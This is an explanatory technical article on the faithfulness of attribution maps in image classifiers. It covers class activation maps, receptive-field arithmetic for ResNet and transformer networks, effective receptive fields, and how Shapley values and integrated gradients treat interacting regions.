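# Faithfulness of local attribution maps in image classifiers with global receptive fields

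## What an attribution map shows and what makes it faithful

An attribution map assigns a number to each pixel, patch or region of an image, estimating how much it contributed to the score an image classifier gave to one class. Software usually displays the map as a heatmap over the photograph, with warm colours where the numbers are high. Engineers use these maps to check what a classifier relies on. For instance, a medical network can learn to diagnose from image artefacts unrelated to the disease. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) argues that an explanation could expose this before the network does harm. This check works only if the map is faithful, meaning that its numbers accurately reflect what the network used. Many popular maps come from the last layers of a deep network, where a single location can draw on most or all of the image,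 so it is hard to assume they are faithful.

### From pixels to a logit

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network passes this grid through a series of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a standard layer that slides a set of small learned filters across its input, sets negative responses to zero, and optionally applies pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The result is a feature map, a grid of feature cells that each hold a vector of activations with one number per filter, or channel. The next layer takes this grid as its input.

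*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of such networks. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, takes an image of 224×224 pixels and shrinks the grid in steps to a final feature map of 7×7 cells with 2,048 activations each. Average pooling replaces the 49 vectors with their mean. For each of 1,000 classes, a linear head then multiplies this mean by that class's weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the class's logit, the raw score before the network turns scores into probabilities.

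A vision transformer, as described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the image into small square patches, for example of 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a vector called a patch token. Layers of self-attention then update every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens across the image.

### The class activation map

Average pooling followed by a linear head lets anyone split a logit into one term per cell. Write a_k for the activation vector of cell k, K for the number of cells, and w and b for the weights and bias of the class. Then the logit is

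z = w · [(1/K) Σ_k a_k] + b = b + (1/K) Σ_k w·a_k

The second step only moves the weights inside the sum. Each cell has its own term, w·a_k / K, and the terms plus the bias add up exactly to the logit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived the identity using a sum instead of a mean and set the bias to zero, which they found made little difference to accuracy. They called the resulting grid a class activation map, or CAM.

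For example, suppose the final feature map has 2×2 cells and two channels, and the class "dog" has weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5.

| Cell | Activations a_k | w·a_k | Term (w·a_k / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 1) | 5 | 1.25 |
| Top right | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.50 |
| Bottom left | (0, 2) | −2 | −0.50 |
| Bottom right | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.50 |

The terms sum to 1.75, and adding the bias of 0.5 gives a logit of 2.25. Pooling first gives the same logit, since the mean vector is (1.5, 1.25) and 2×1.5 − 1.25 + 0.5 = 2.25. A different class has different weights and therefore a different map. If "ball" has weights (−1, 2), the bottom-left cell contributes 1.00 to the "ball" logit and −0.50 to the "dog" logit.

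The bias belongs to no single cell. *Probing the Probes* (2025) spreads it evenly across the cells so that the map alone sums to the logit. This shifts every cell by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applies the whole head, including the bias, to each cell separately, so the image's logit is the average of the cells' logits. The same arithmetic holds for a transformer that averages its patch tokens, but not for the original vision transformer, which computes the class from an extra token, or for any network with a nonlinear head.

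To make a picture, software stretches the small grid to the size of the image. If the image in the example has 8×8 pixels, each cell covers 4×4 pixels, and the crudest method copies 1.25 into all sixteen pixels at the top left. Bilinear interpolation, a common choice, blends neighbouring values, so the top row of pixels becomes 1.25, 1.25, 1.16, 0.97, 0.78, 0.59, 0.50, 0.50. This smooth gradation adds no real detail, because it is computed entirely from four numbers. In ResNet-50 each cell covers 32×32 pixels.

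### The pixels under a cell

The identity is exact for feature cells. Stretching the map over the photograph adds the claim that each cell's term describes the pixels under that cell. Whether this claim holds is the central question about these maps, and the answer depends on the cell's receptive field, the set of input pixels that can affect it. A cell in a first layer of 3×3 filters depends on a 3×3 square of pixels, a cell in a second such layer depends on a 5×5 square, and the square keeps growing with depth. In a vision transformer, one layer of global self-attention is enough to give every token a receptive field that covers the whole image.

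Zhou and colleagues expected each unit to respond to a visual pattern somewhere within its receptive field, and they took the enlarged map to identify the relevant regions of the image. The second claim follows from the first only if the receptive field, or at least the part of it that most affects the unit, stays close to the image square beneath the cell. Practitioners still read maps this way. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) matches each cell of a 14×14 map to a 16×16 patch of the input and treats the map as a coarse guide to the region the network uses to distinguish classes. This match gives the cell's position correctly but does not establish which parts of the image the cell's information came from.

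Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested the assumption on ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. They altered an image in small steps to push the activations of one cell towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a local part such as the head or an ear, while others drew on much of the body and the background. In face-recognition networks, cells in the top row stayed fairly local in a shallower network but drew on the middle of the face in deeper ones. These results come from example images rather than an average over many, so they show that the assumption can fail, but not how often.

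Karjauv tested five classifiers on the ImageNet validation set. In all five, at least one cell over the object had the correct class as its top class in more than 90% of images. The cells evidently hold some spatial information, although one correct cell is a lenient standard. But in two transformer-based models, Swin and MaxViT, at least one cell over the background also had the correct class on top in about 90% of images. When Karjauv covered the object, that share fell to 35.8% and 37.9%, so much of the evidence for the object in background cells had apparently come from the object. In three convolutional networks, the background share started lower, between 34.5% and 55.3%, and fell to between 24.6% and 34.7%. As Karjauv warns, covering an object also produces an image unlike those in training, and this may explain part of each drop.

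### Three families of method

CAM is a post-hoc method, meaning it explains a trained network without changing it. Most post-hoc methods for images use activations, gradients or perturbations of the input, though surveys group them differently. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) adds a fourth group for methods that combine pixel scores into larger regions.

Activation-based methods build the map from a feature map, usually a late one, as CAM does. Grad-CAM extends CAM to networks without a pooled linear head by taking the channel weights from gradients. Both methods are quick to compute and class-specific, and both enlarge the map to the size of the image.

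Gradient-based methods measure how the logit responds to a tiny change in each pixel. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates a deep network near a given image with a linear function. The map's value at each pixel is the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. The map has one value per pixel, so it needs no enlargement, but Samek and colleagues point out that in very deep networks the gradient can vary almost like white noise, which makes the map noisy too.

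Perturbation-based methods change the image and record what happens to the output. Occlusion is the simplest: cover patch i, run the network again, and take the drop

R_i = f(image) − f(image with patch i covered)

as the patch's score, then repeat for every patch. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian but left a ball in view, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". LIME, a relative of occlusion, perturbs the image many times and fits a simple linear model to the results. All such methods have to settle what "covered" means, since a grey or black square brings its own sharp edges into the picture.

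### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map can convince people without being right about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Their paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to images. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one that persuades a judge to trust a prediction of reoffending. They argue that human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need an explanation.

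Localisation accuracy is a weak test of faithfulness because people decided where the correct boxes lie. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around the most strongly highlighted part of their maps and reached a top-5 error of 37.1% on the ImageNet localisation test, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an earlier network trained with box annotations. This is a striking result for finding objects, but a faithful map could score badly on the same test. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, for example, a faithful map would highlight the water instead of the boat.

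*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) measures plausibility and faithfulness separately for a network that estimates pulse from video of a face. It measures plausibility as the share of the map that falls on facial skin, and faithfulness by perturbation, with positions sorted into eight groups by their scores.

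*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly, relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model's training covered. A map can therefore be faithful for small blurs but not for grey squares. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness measured by degree, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so critics will always find a counterexample. They add that heatmaps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, which they decline to endorse.

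### Three readings of a map

A reader may use a map to learn where the evidence lies, how much each region adds to the logit, or what removing a region would do. The 2×2 example shows why it is a mistake to treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

The top-left cell adds exactly 1.25 to the "dog" logit. This number does not show where in the image the evidence lies, because the cell's vector (3, 1) may depend heavily on pixels elsewhere. It also does not predict the effect of removing that part of the image. Suppose the top-left quarter of the photograph is covered, and the activations change to (1, 1) at the top left and (0, 0) at the top right, while the bottom cells stay the same. The terms become 0.25, 0, −0.50 and 0.50, and the logit falls from 2.25 to 0.75. This drop of 1.50 is larger than the top-left cell's contribution of 1.25 because the top-right cell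 also depended on the covered pixels.

In real networks too, strong activation in one channel can be a poor guide to the effect of removing part of the image. In one of the photographs that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

Gradients don't fit neatly into any of the three readings. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) separates methods that describe the response to infinitesimal changes from those that describe a feature's marginal effect against a baseline, such as a black image. For example, where the logit has levelled off, a tiny change to a pixel can have almost no effect even though replacing the pixel with its baseline value would have a large one. The textbook *Introduction to Computer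 Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which turns a statement about sensitivity into one about location. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues for testing maps by perturbation because neither sensitivity nor activation shows that a region would be enough to produce the prediction by itself.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics behind these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They treat the removal question as causal and say that answering it with most attribution methods requires further assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*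 (2022) proves that even when a method's scores are complete (they sum to the output's difference from a baseline) and linear, a user who tries to infer from them how the output would change with a feature may do no better than random guessing.

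## Mathematics of where deep features get their information

In a convolutional network, the layers' kernel sizes and strides determine, before any training, how much of the image can affect a feature cell. It is harder to establish how much of that region actually affects the cell, and the usual defence of enlarged maps depends on this.

### How the receptive field grows

Layer l slides a kernel of width k_l across its input, moving it s_l cells at a time. This step is the stride. Let r_l be the width in pixels of the receptive field of a cell after layer l, and let j_l be the jump, the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring cells. Starting from r_0 = j_0 = 1,

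r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l − 1) j_{l-1}

j_l = j_{l-1} s_l

A kernel of width k_l spans k_l neighbouring cells, so it widens the receptive field by k_l − 1 times the distance between those cells, measured in input pixels. A stride adds no width in its own layer but multiplies the width that every later layer adds. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives a closed form in which the final width is 1 plus the sum over layers of (k_l − 1) times the product of all earlier strides. If a network has several paths from image to cell, as a ResNet does because of its shortcuts, the path with the widest receptive field sets the size.

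ResNet-50 starts with a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 pooling layer, both with stride 2, followed by four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block has one 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions, which do not widen the receptive field. In the widely used torchvision version, the first 3×3 convolution in each of the last three stages has stride 2.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Added width | Receptive field | Jump afterwards |
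|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 convolution | 6×1 = 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 3×3 pooling | 2×2 = 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Stage 1, 3 blocks | 3×(2×4) = 24 | 35 | 4 |
| Stage 2, 4 blocks | 2×4 + 3×(2×8) = 56 | 91 | 8 |
| Stage 3, 6 blocks | 2×8 + 5×(2×16) = 176 | 267 | 16 |
| Stage 4, 3 blocks | 2×16 + 2×(2×32) = 160 | 427 | 32 |

The input is 224 pixels wide, so the final receptive field is almost twice as wide as the image. The receptive field first becomes wider than the image in the fifth block of stage 3. If the stride is in the 1×1 convolution that opens a block, the 3×3 convolution works on an already coarser grid, and the last three widths become 99, 291 and 483. Araujo and colleagues report 483 for a TensorFlow version of the network, and *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) reports 427 for the torchvision version.

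The position of the field matters as well as its width. With ResNet-50's usual padding, the formula from Araujo and colleagues places the centres of the 7×7 cells' fields at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192 in each direction. Each field extends 213 pixels to either side of its centre, so the fields of 36 of the 49 cells cover the entire image, and those of the 13 cells in the top row and left column miss only a ten-pixel strip at the opposite edge. The centre of each field is also at the top-left corner of the 32×32 square that a heatmap gives the cell, about 16 pixels from the middle of the square in each direction.

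Older networks had smaller receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues list 195 pixels for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16, compared with 1,507 for ResNet-152 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. The problem also affects methods other than CAM, such as prototype networks, which explain a prediction by showing a crop of the image that supposedly resembles a learned example. Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, point out that the crop does not match the 427-pixel receptive field of a ResNet-50 backbone. When they drew the actual receptive field on retinal scans, the box was too large to be informative.

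In a vision transformer there is no gradual growth to calculate. Self-attention computes the new vector of token i as

o_i = Σ_m α_im v_m, with α_im = exp(q_i·k_m / √d) / Σ_n exp(q_i·k_n / √d)

where q, k and v are linear functions of the tokens and d is the length of the vectors q and k. An exponential is never zero, so every patch gets some positive weight in every token's update, which is why one layer is enough. Swin is an exception, because it restricts attention to windows and widens the field over several layers, much as a convolutional network does.

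### From repeated convolution to a Gaussian

A cell's receptive field includes every pixel that can affect it, however weakly. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) defines the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible effect on the cell, measured by the derivative of the cell's activation with respect to each pixel. Luo, Li and colleagues compute this derivative by setting the gradient to 1 at the central cell and 0 at all others, then propagating it back to the image.

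Their simplest case is a stack of n layers with one channel, stride 1, no nonlinearity and all weights equal to 1. Passing the gradient back through a layer convolves it with the kernel, so n layers convolve a single spike with the kernel n times. A square kernel of ones is the product of a horizontal and a vertical kernel, so it is enough to work in one dimension. With a kernel of width 2, the gradients are the rows of Pascal's triangle:

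1, 1 → 1, 2, 1 → 1, 3, 3, 1 → 1, 4, 6, 4, 1

The value at position t after n layers is the binomial coefficient "n choose t", which counts the paths from the pixel at position t to the cell. This count falls from many near the centre to only one at the edge.

A kernel of width 3 gives 1, 1, 1, then 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and so on. Dividing these counts by their total, 3^n, turns them into probabilities. The value at position t is then the chance that n independent random steps of −1, 0 or +1 add up to t. By the central limit theorem, this distribution approaches a Gaussian whose variance is n times the variance of one step. For a kernel of width k, the variance of one step is (k² − 1)/12, so the standard deviation is

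σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

The effective field therefore grows in proportion to √n, while the theoretical width, 1 + n(k − 1), grows linearly with n. The effective field's share of the theoretical field shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

For 20 layers of 3×3 kernels, the theoretical width is 1 + 20×2 = 41 pixels and the standard deviation is √(20×8/12), about 3.65 pixels. The central pixel of a row has 377,379,369 paths to the cell, compared with one for the pixel at either end. About 92% of the total gradient falls in the central 15×15 square, which is 13% of the area of the theoretical field. With 80 layers, the theoretical width nearly quadruples to 161 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles to 7.3.

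Real networks do not have weights of 1. If the weights are random with a mean of zero, the expected gradient is zero everywhere, so Luo and colleagues apply the argument to the variance of the gradient, which is given by the same repeated convolution up to a constant factor. They extend this to ReLU, the nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, by assuming that activations are symmetric around zero and that the nonlinearity's gradients are independent of the weights. These assumptions are reasonable for a newly initialised network but much less so for a trained one, and the theory does not cover how training changes the weights.

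### Depth, strides, shortcuts and training

Luo and colleagues first checked the theory on artificial networks with 3×3 kernels. They counted the pixels whose gradient exceeded about 4.5% of the value at the centre and took the square root as the size of the effective field. On logarithmic scales, this size grew with depth at a slope of 0.56, compared with a predicted 0.5. Its ratio to the theoretical width had a slope of −0.43, compared with a predicted −0.5. The fields were almost perfectly Gaussian without a nonlinearity and slightly less so with ReLU.

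Subsampling widens the effective field considerably, as Luo and colleagues saw when they gave 3 of 15 layers a stride of 2. This happens because each random step in a layer with jump j is j times as long, so the layer contributes j²(k² − 1)/12 to the variance. Adding up these contributions for torchvision's ResNet-50, with equal weights and no shortcuts, gives a standard deviation of about 51 pixels. The three 3×3 convolutions in the last stage supply 59% of the variance.

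Shortcuts have the opposite effect, because they let the gradient pass through a block without spreading. If the shortcut and a 3×3 convolution carry equal weight in every block, half of the random steps have length zero. This halves the variance and reduces the standard deviation after 20 blocks from 3.65 to 2.58 pixels.

Training tends to widen the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with 17 blocks on the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, and its effective field grew substantially during training but still did not fill the image. In a second network, for labelling street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and the effective diameter grew from about 100 pixels to about 150. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) found a similar effect in a vision transformer, where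 fields measured by gradients widened from layer to layer in the trained network but barely widened in the untrained one. Self-attention makes every theoretical field global from the first layer, so theoretical size cannot explain this difference.

Kim, Choi and colleagues took the central cell of the last 7×7 feature map in trained ResNets and computed its gradient for each of many bird photographs. They discarded the negative values, averaged the rest and fitted a Gaussian to the result.

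| Network | Theoretical width | Fitted standard deviations (horizontal, vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64.8, 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60.1, 60.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 60.6, 58.7 |

Tripling the depth left the effective field about the same size, which contradicts growth with √n. The values in the last column are also well above the 2.58 or 3.65 pixels of the textbook stack, mainly because of the strides. Kim and colleagues also found a checkerboard pattern inside the Gaussian, because odd-width kernels with stride 2 cover some pixels more often than others. Gradient-based attribution maps inherit this pattern, so two adjacent pixels can receive quite different scores for reasons unrelated to the image.

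### Exact over cells but not over pixels

The CAM identity splits a logit into the terms w·a_k / K. Each activation vector is a function of the image patches, a_k(x_1, …, x_K). The identity holds exactly for any such functions, whether each cell depends only on its own patch or on all of them. The fact that the terms add up to the logit is therefore not evidence that a term describes the pixels under its cell.

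The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the match between feature-map cells and input pixels as a separate assumption of CAM. It describes this assumption as unclear for transformers too, because they lack translational equivariance, meaning that shifting the input does not shift their features in the same way.

A network with two patches is enough to show the problem. Let x1 and x2 be the contents of the patches, with 0 for a blank patch, and let the logit be the sum of two cell scores:

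g1 = x1·x2, g2 = 0

At x = (1, 1) the logit is 1, and the map assigns 1 to the first cell and 0 to the second. These values are correct for the cells, but the map gives patch 2 no credit even though blanking it changes the input to (1, 0) and lowers the logit to 0.

Another network could compute g1 = 0 and g2 = x1·x2. It would return the same logit as the first network for every image, but its map at (1, 1) would be (0, 1). The map depends on where the network stores the product, which no one could determine from inputs and outputs alone.

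The mismatch also occurs without the multiplication, when the patches do not interact. Let g1 = x2 and g2 = x1, so that each cell carries only the content of the other patch. The logit is x1 + x2, so the contributions are unambiguous. At x = (1, 3), patch 1 contributes 1 and patch 2 contributes 3, but the map assigns 3 to patch 1 and 1 to patch 2. A convolutional or attention layer that moves information between positions can cause this swap, and nothing in the training of a classifier penalises it, because pooling discards the positions of the cells.

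### The defence from small, centred fields

Defenders of enlarged maps can reply that real networks do not swap patches like this. If most of a cell's gradient falls near the pixels beneath it, the enlarged map should be roughly right, only somewhat blurred. Luo and colleagues give some support for this, arguing that a slowly growing effective field preserves much local information through many layers, so deep features may retain their positions.

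Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, turned this idea into a method. They object to bilinear interpolation because it blends only neighbouring cells and ignores how far each cell reaches. In their method, every cell spreads its score over the image as a Gaussian as wide as the effective field:

L(x, y) = Σ_{i,j} L_ij exp{ −[(x − (W/u)i)² / 2σ_X² + (y − (H/v)j)² / 2σ_Y²] }

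Here L_ij is the score of cell (i, j), W×H is the size of the image in pixels and u×v is the size of the feature map. For the 14×14 map of VGG-16, the measured standard deviations were 31.8 and 33.4 pixels, about twice the 16-pixel spacing of the cells. The Gaussian fitted the average gradient with an R² of 0.99.

To test the maps, they used each one as a mask that dimmed the low-scoring pixels, and recorded how much the network's confidence dropped. The average drop was 21.9% for the new maps, compared with 46.6% for Grad-CAM and 36.8% for its successor Grad-CAM++. Much of this advantage came from the breadth of the new maps, which left more of the image visible. When every method kept half of the pixels, the drops were 39.9% for the new maps, 47.9% for Grad-CAM and 45.6% for Grad-CAM++. The remaining gain of 6 to 8 percentage points does not come from the Gaussian alone, because the method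 also replaces Grad-CAM's averaged channel weights with a separate gradient for each cell.

Gaussian enlargement shows a map's resolution more accurately than bilinear interpolation, but the values no longer add up to the logit. Simple rescaling cannot fully fix this, because a corner cell can lose up to three quarters of its Gaussian beyond the edge of the image. The more serious limitation is that every cell gets the same blur in every image. If one cell's evidence comes from a dog's head and another's from a ball at the far side of the photograph, the method still spreads both scores symmetrically around the cells' own positions.

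The measured widths also support the defence less than the word "centred" suggests. If the Gaussian that Kim, Choi and colleagues fitted to ResNet-50 is accurate, and we cut it off at the edges of the image, the 32×32 square beneath a central cell receives about 5% of the gradient. An even spread over all 49 squares would give each 2%. The peak is in approximately the right place, but about 95% of the cell's sensitivity lies outside the square that the heatmap colours.

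### Fields of newer architectures

Many newer networks are designed to have a wider effective field. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) introduced RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels up to 31×31. It also measured the smallest rectangle that holds a given share of the gradient in a 1024×1024 image. *FFNet* (2024) applied the same measure to other networks, including DeiT, a standard vision transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 7×7 kernels.

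| Network | Area holding 50% of the gradient | Area holding 99% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| Swin-B | 3.6% | 41.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| FastViT-MA36 | 10.0% | 97.5% |
| DeiT-B | 24.5% | 98.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | not given | 98.6% |

ResNet-101 looks local in this table partly because the image is so large. An area of 22.4% is a square about 485 pixels wide, more than twice the width of an ordinary 224-pixel input. The DeiT figures still show a peak, though a broad one. If the gradient were spread evenly, half of it would fill 50% of the area.

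More recent comparisons are mostly pictures, which show the shape of a field better than its size. Wang and Xi (2025), in *UniConvNet*, averaged gradients over 1,000 images at 224 pixels. In ResNet-101, a pixel's influence fell steadily with distance from the centre. In SLaK and UniRepLKNet, two networks with very large kernels, the field was wider but no longer Gaussian, because some pixels in odd positions had a strong influence or pixels at different distances had a similar influence. Wang and Xi regard this as a defect and combine kernels of 7, 9 and 11 pixels to obtain a wide, peaked field. Whether the field is centred therefore depends on the network's design, and the Gaussian limit does not guarantee it.

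State-space models, which pass information along a sequence of patches, depart further from the Gaussian. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) describes the field of VMamba-T, one such model, as global with cross-shaped artefacts caused by its scan directions. In the same comparison, the fields of ResNet-50 and Swin-T were local, and that of DeiT-S was global but centred. *SF-Mamba* (2026) examines MambaVision, which scans in one direction only. In its scanning layers, a cell receives information from patches further down the image only through convolutions, so its field is lopsided and a symmetrical Gaussian would misrepresent it. *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) describes its own model's field as smooth, symmetric and globally uniform. Such a field helps the model gather context, but if the description is accurate, a cell's position reveals almost nothing about which pixels it depends on. Each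 of these three papers uses its pictures to promote its own architecture.

CAM can outline objects even in networks with wide receptive fields. Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, applied plain CAM to RepLKNet and obtained acceptable boxes for 91.0% of bird photographs, against 73.2% for CAM on a ResNet. They attribute the improvement mainly to better feature maps, not larger effective fields. In ConvNeXt, maps made only from channels with negative weights, which count against the class, located objects in ImageNet about as accurately as maps made from the positive channels (61.2% and 61.0%). So a map can outline an object well even when its cells draw on most of the image, and a good outline does not show that the highlighted activations raised the score.

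### An average gradient is not a bound

Even a narrow effective field would not show which parts of a particular photograph a cell depends on. Kim and colleagues note that the gradient for a single image is sparse and varies between images, and that the smooth Gaussian appears only after averaging over many. They also average over all channels of the feature map, whereas CAM weights the channels by class, so a few channels with unusually wide fields could dominate the score for one class and barely affect the average.

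A gradient also describes only tiny changes, while covering a patch is a large one. The two are related by an exact formula. If x is the image and x′ is the altered image, the change in a cell's score is

g(x) − g(x′) = ∫₀¹ ∇g(x′ + t(x − x′)) · (x − x′) dt

The result depends on the gradient at every point on the path between these two images. The average gradient over other photographs does not appear in the formula and does not limit the result.

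Suppose that in the two-patch network, with g1 = x1·x2 as before, patch 2 contains 1 in every image, while patch 1 contains 1 in 1% of images and is otherwise blank. The derivative of g1 with respect to x1 is x2, which averages 1, and the derivative with respect to x2 is x1, which averages 0.01. By the usual measure, the first cell's field is almost perfectly local, with 99% of its gradient on its own patch. But the cell has a non-zero score only when both patches contain 1, and in those images, blanking patch 2 removes the entire score. The average gradient on patch 2 is low because it includes the 99% of images in which the cell is inactive and the map has no score to explain.

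Many units in deep classifiers behave like this gate, staying inactive on most images and responding to a combination of features on a few. Zhang and Günther's pictures of the bear suggest that broad dependence occurs in individual photographs. A narrow effective field makes an enlarged map more credible on average, but checking whether the map is right for one image requires changing that image's distant pixels and seeing whether the cell's score changes.

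## Mathematical limits of giving each region one number

Even if every score in an attribution map described exactly the pixels beneath it, the map would still reduce the network's use of each patch to one number. One number is enough when patches contribute to the logit independently. But if the effect of one patch depends on whether another is visible, one number cannot give both how much the logit changes when the patch is shown alone and how much it changes when only that patch is removed.

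### Completeness, integrated gradients and Shapley values

Many attribution methods aim for completeness, which means that the scores R_i of all regions sum to the difference between the logit of the image x and the logit of a baseline x′, such as a black image:

Σ_i R_i = f(x) − f(x′)

The terms of a CAM have a similar property over feature cells, with the bias in place of the baseline's logit.

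Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, achieve completeness with a method called integrated gradients. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the image and accumulates each pixel's gradient on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Integrated gradients scores a region by summing the attributions of its pixels. Unlike a plain gradient, it still gives a feature a nonzero attribution where the output has levelled off. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the full change of 1 to x.

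The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are regions. Start from the baseline, reveal the regions one at a time in random order, and record how much the logit changes when region i appears. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

N is the set of all n regions, and f(S) is the logit when only the regions in S are visible. SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods, is based on Shapley values. Their appeal is that no other method satisfies four axioms at once. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists these as completeness (which it calls efficiency), symmetry, linearity and a zero score for regions that never affect the logit.

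Samek and colleagues show that occlusion and Shapley values agree when the logit is a sum of functions that each depend on one region, and that integrated gradients agrees with them when the model is linear. When regions interact, even two complete methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2) at x = (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the path, while the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, but integrated gradients gives x2 no credit even though resetting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

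### Two functions with the same map

Two functions of two patches show what a complete map leaves out. Let 1 mean that a patch is visible and 0 that it is blank:

AND = x1·x2, OR = max(x1, x2)

A classifier would resemble AND if it recognised a bicycle only when the wheels and handlebars were both present. It would resemble OR if either of two dogs in a photograph were enough for the class "dog". Both functions give a logit of 1 at x = (1, 1) and 0 at x = (0, 0).

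| Measurement, for patches 1 and 2 | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with only that patch visible | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gain from adding the patch to a blank image | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Loss from covering the patch (occlusion) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

If the score is the AND of two patches, a patch contributes 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added second. If the score is the OR, it contributes 1 when added first and 0 when added second. Each patch averages ½ under both functions, so the Shapley maps are identical. Yet removing one patch lowers the AND score from 1 to 0 and leaves the OR score unchanged.

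Integrated gradients also fails to distinguish AND from OR. For AND, the gradient with respect to x1 is x2, which equals t along the path, and the integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½. For OR, the method is undefined because the path follows the function's crease at x1 = x2. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) uses this function to show that differentiability almost everywhere, the usual condition for completeness, is too weak. The function must be differentiable at almost every point of the path. The smooth function x1 + x2 − x1·x2 matches OR whenever each patch is either visible or blank, and its integrated gradients are ½ and ½. Any complete method that treats interchangeable patches equally must return (½, ½) for both AND and OR.

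Occlusion distinguishes AND from OR, but its scores sum to 2 for AND and to 0 for OR. The OR map is blank even though the two patches together hold all the evidence. Adding patches one at a time to a blank image instead gives each patch a score of 0 for AND.

One decomposition explains all these numbers. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, use the Möbius transform, which writes any function of visible regions as a sum of terms a(T), one for each set of regions T. A term counts only when all the regions in T are visible. AND has a single term, a({1,2}) = 1. OR has a({1}) = a({2}) = 1 and a({1,2}) = −1, a correction for counting the same evidence twice. For any function, the measurements in the table then become:

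- gain from adding region i to a blank image: a({i})
- loss from covering region i: Σ_{T∋i} a(T)
- Shapley value: Σ_{T∋i} a(T) / |T|

The change in output from adding a region to a blank image includes none of the joint terms. The change from occluding a region includes the full value of every joint term that involves it, while its Shapley value includes an equal share of each. With two patches, the drop in output from covering one patch therefore differs from that patch's Shapley value by exactly half the joint term.

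### What the impossibility theorems establish

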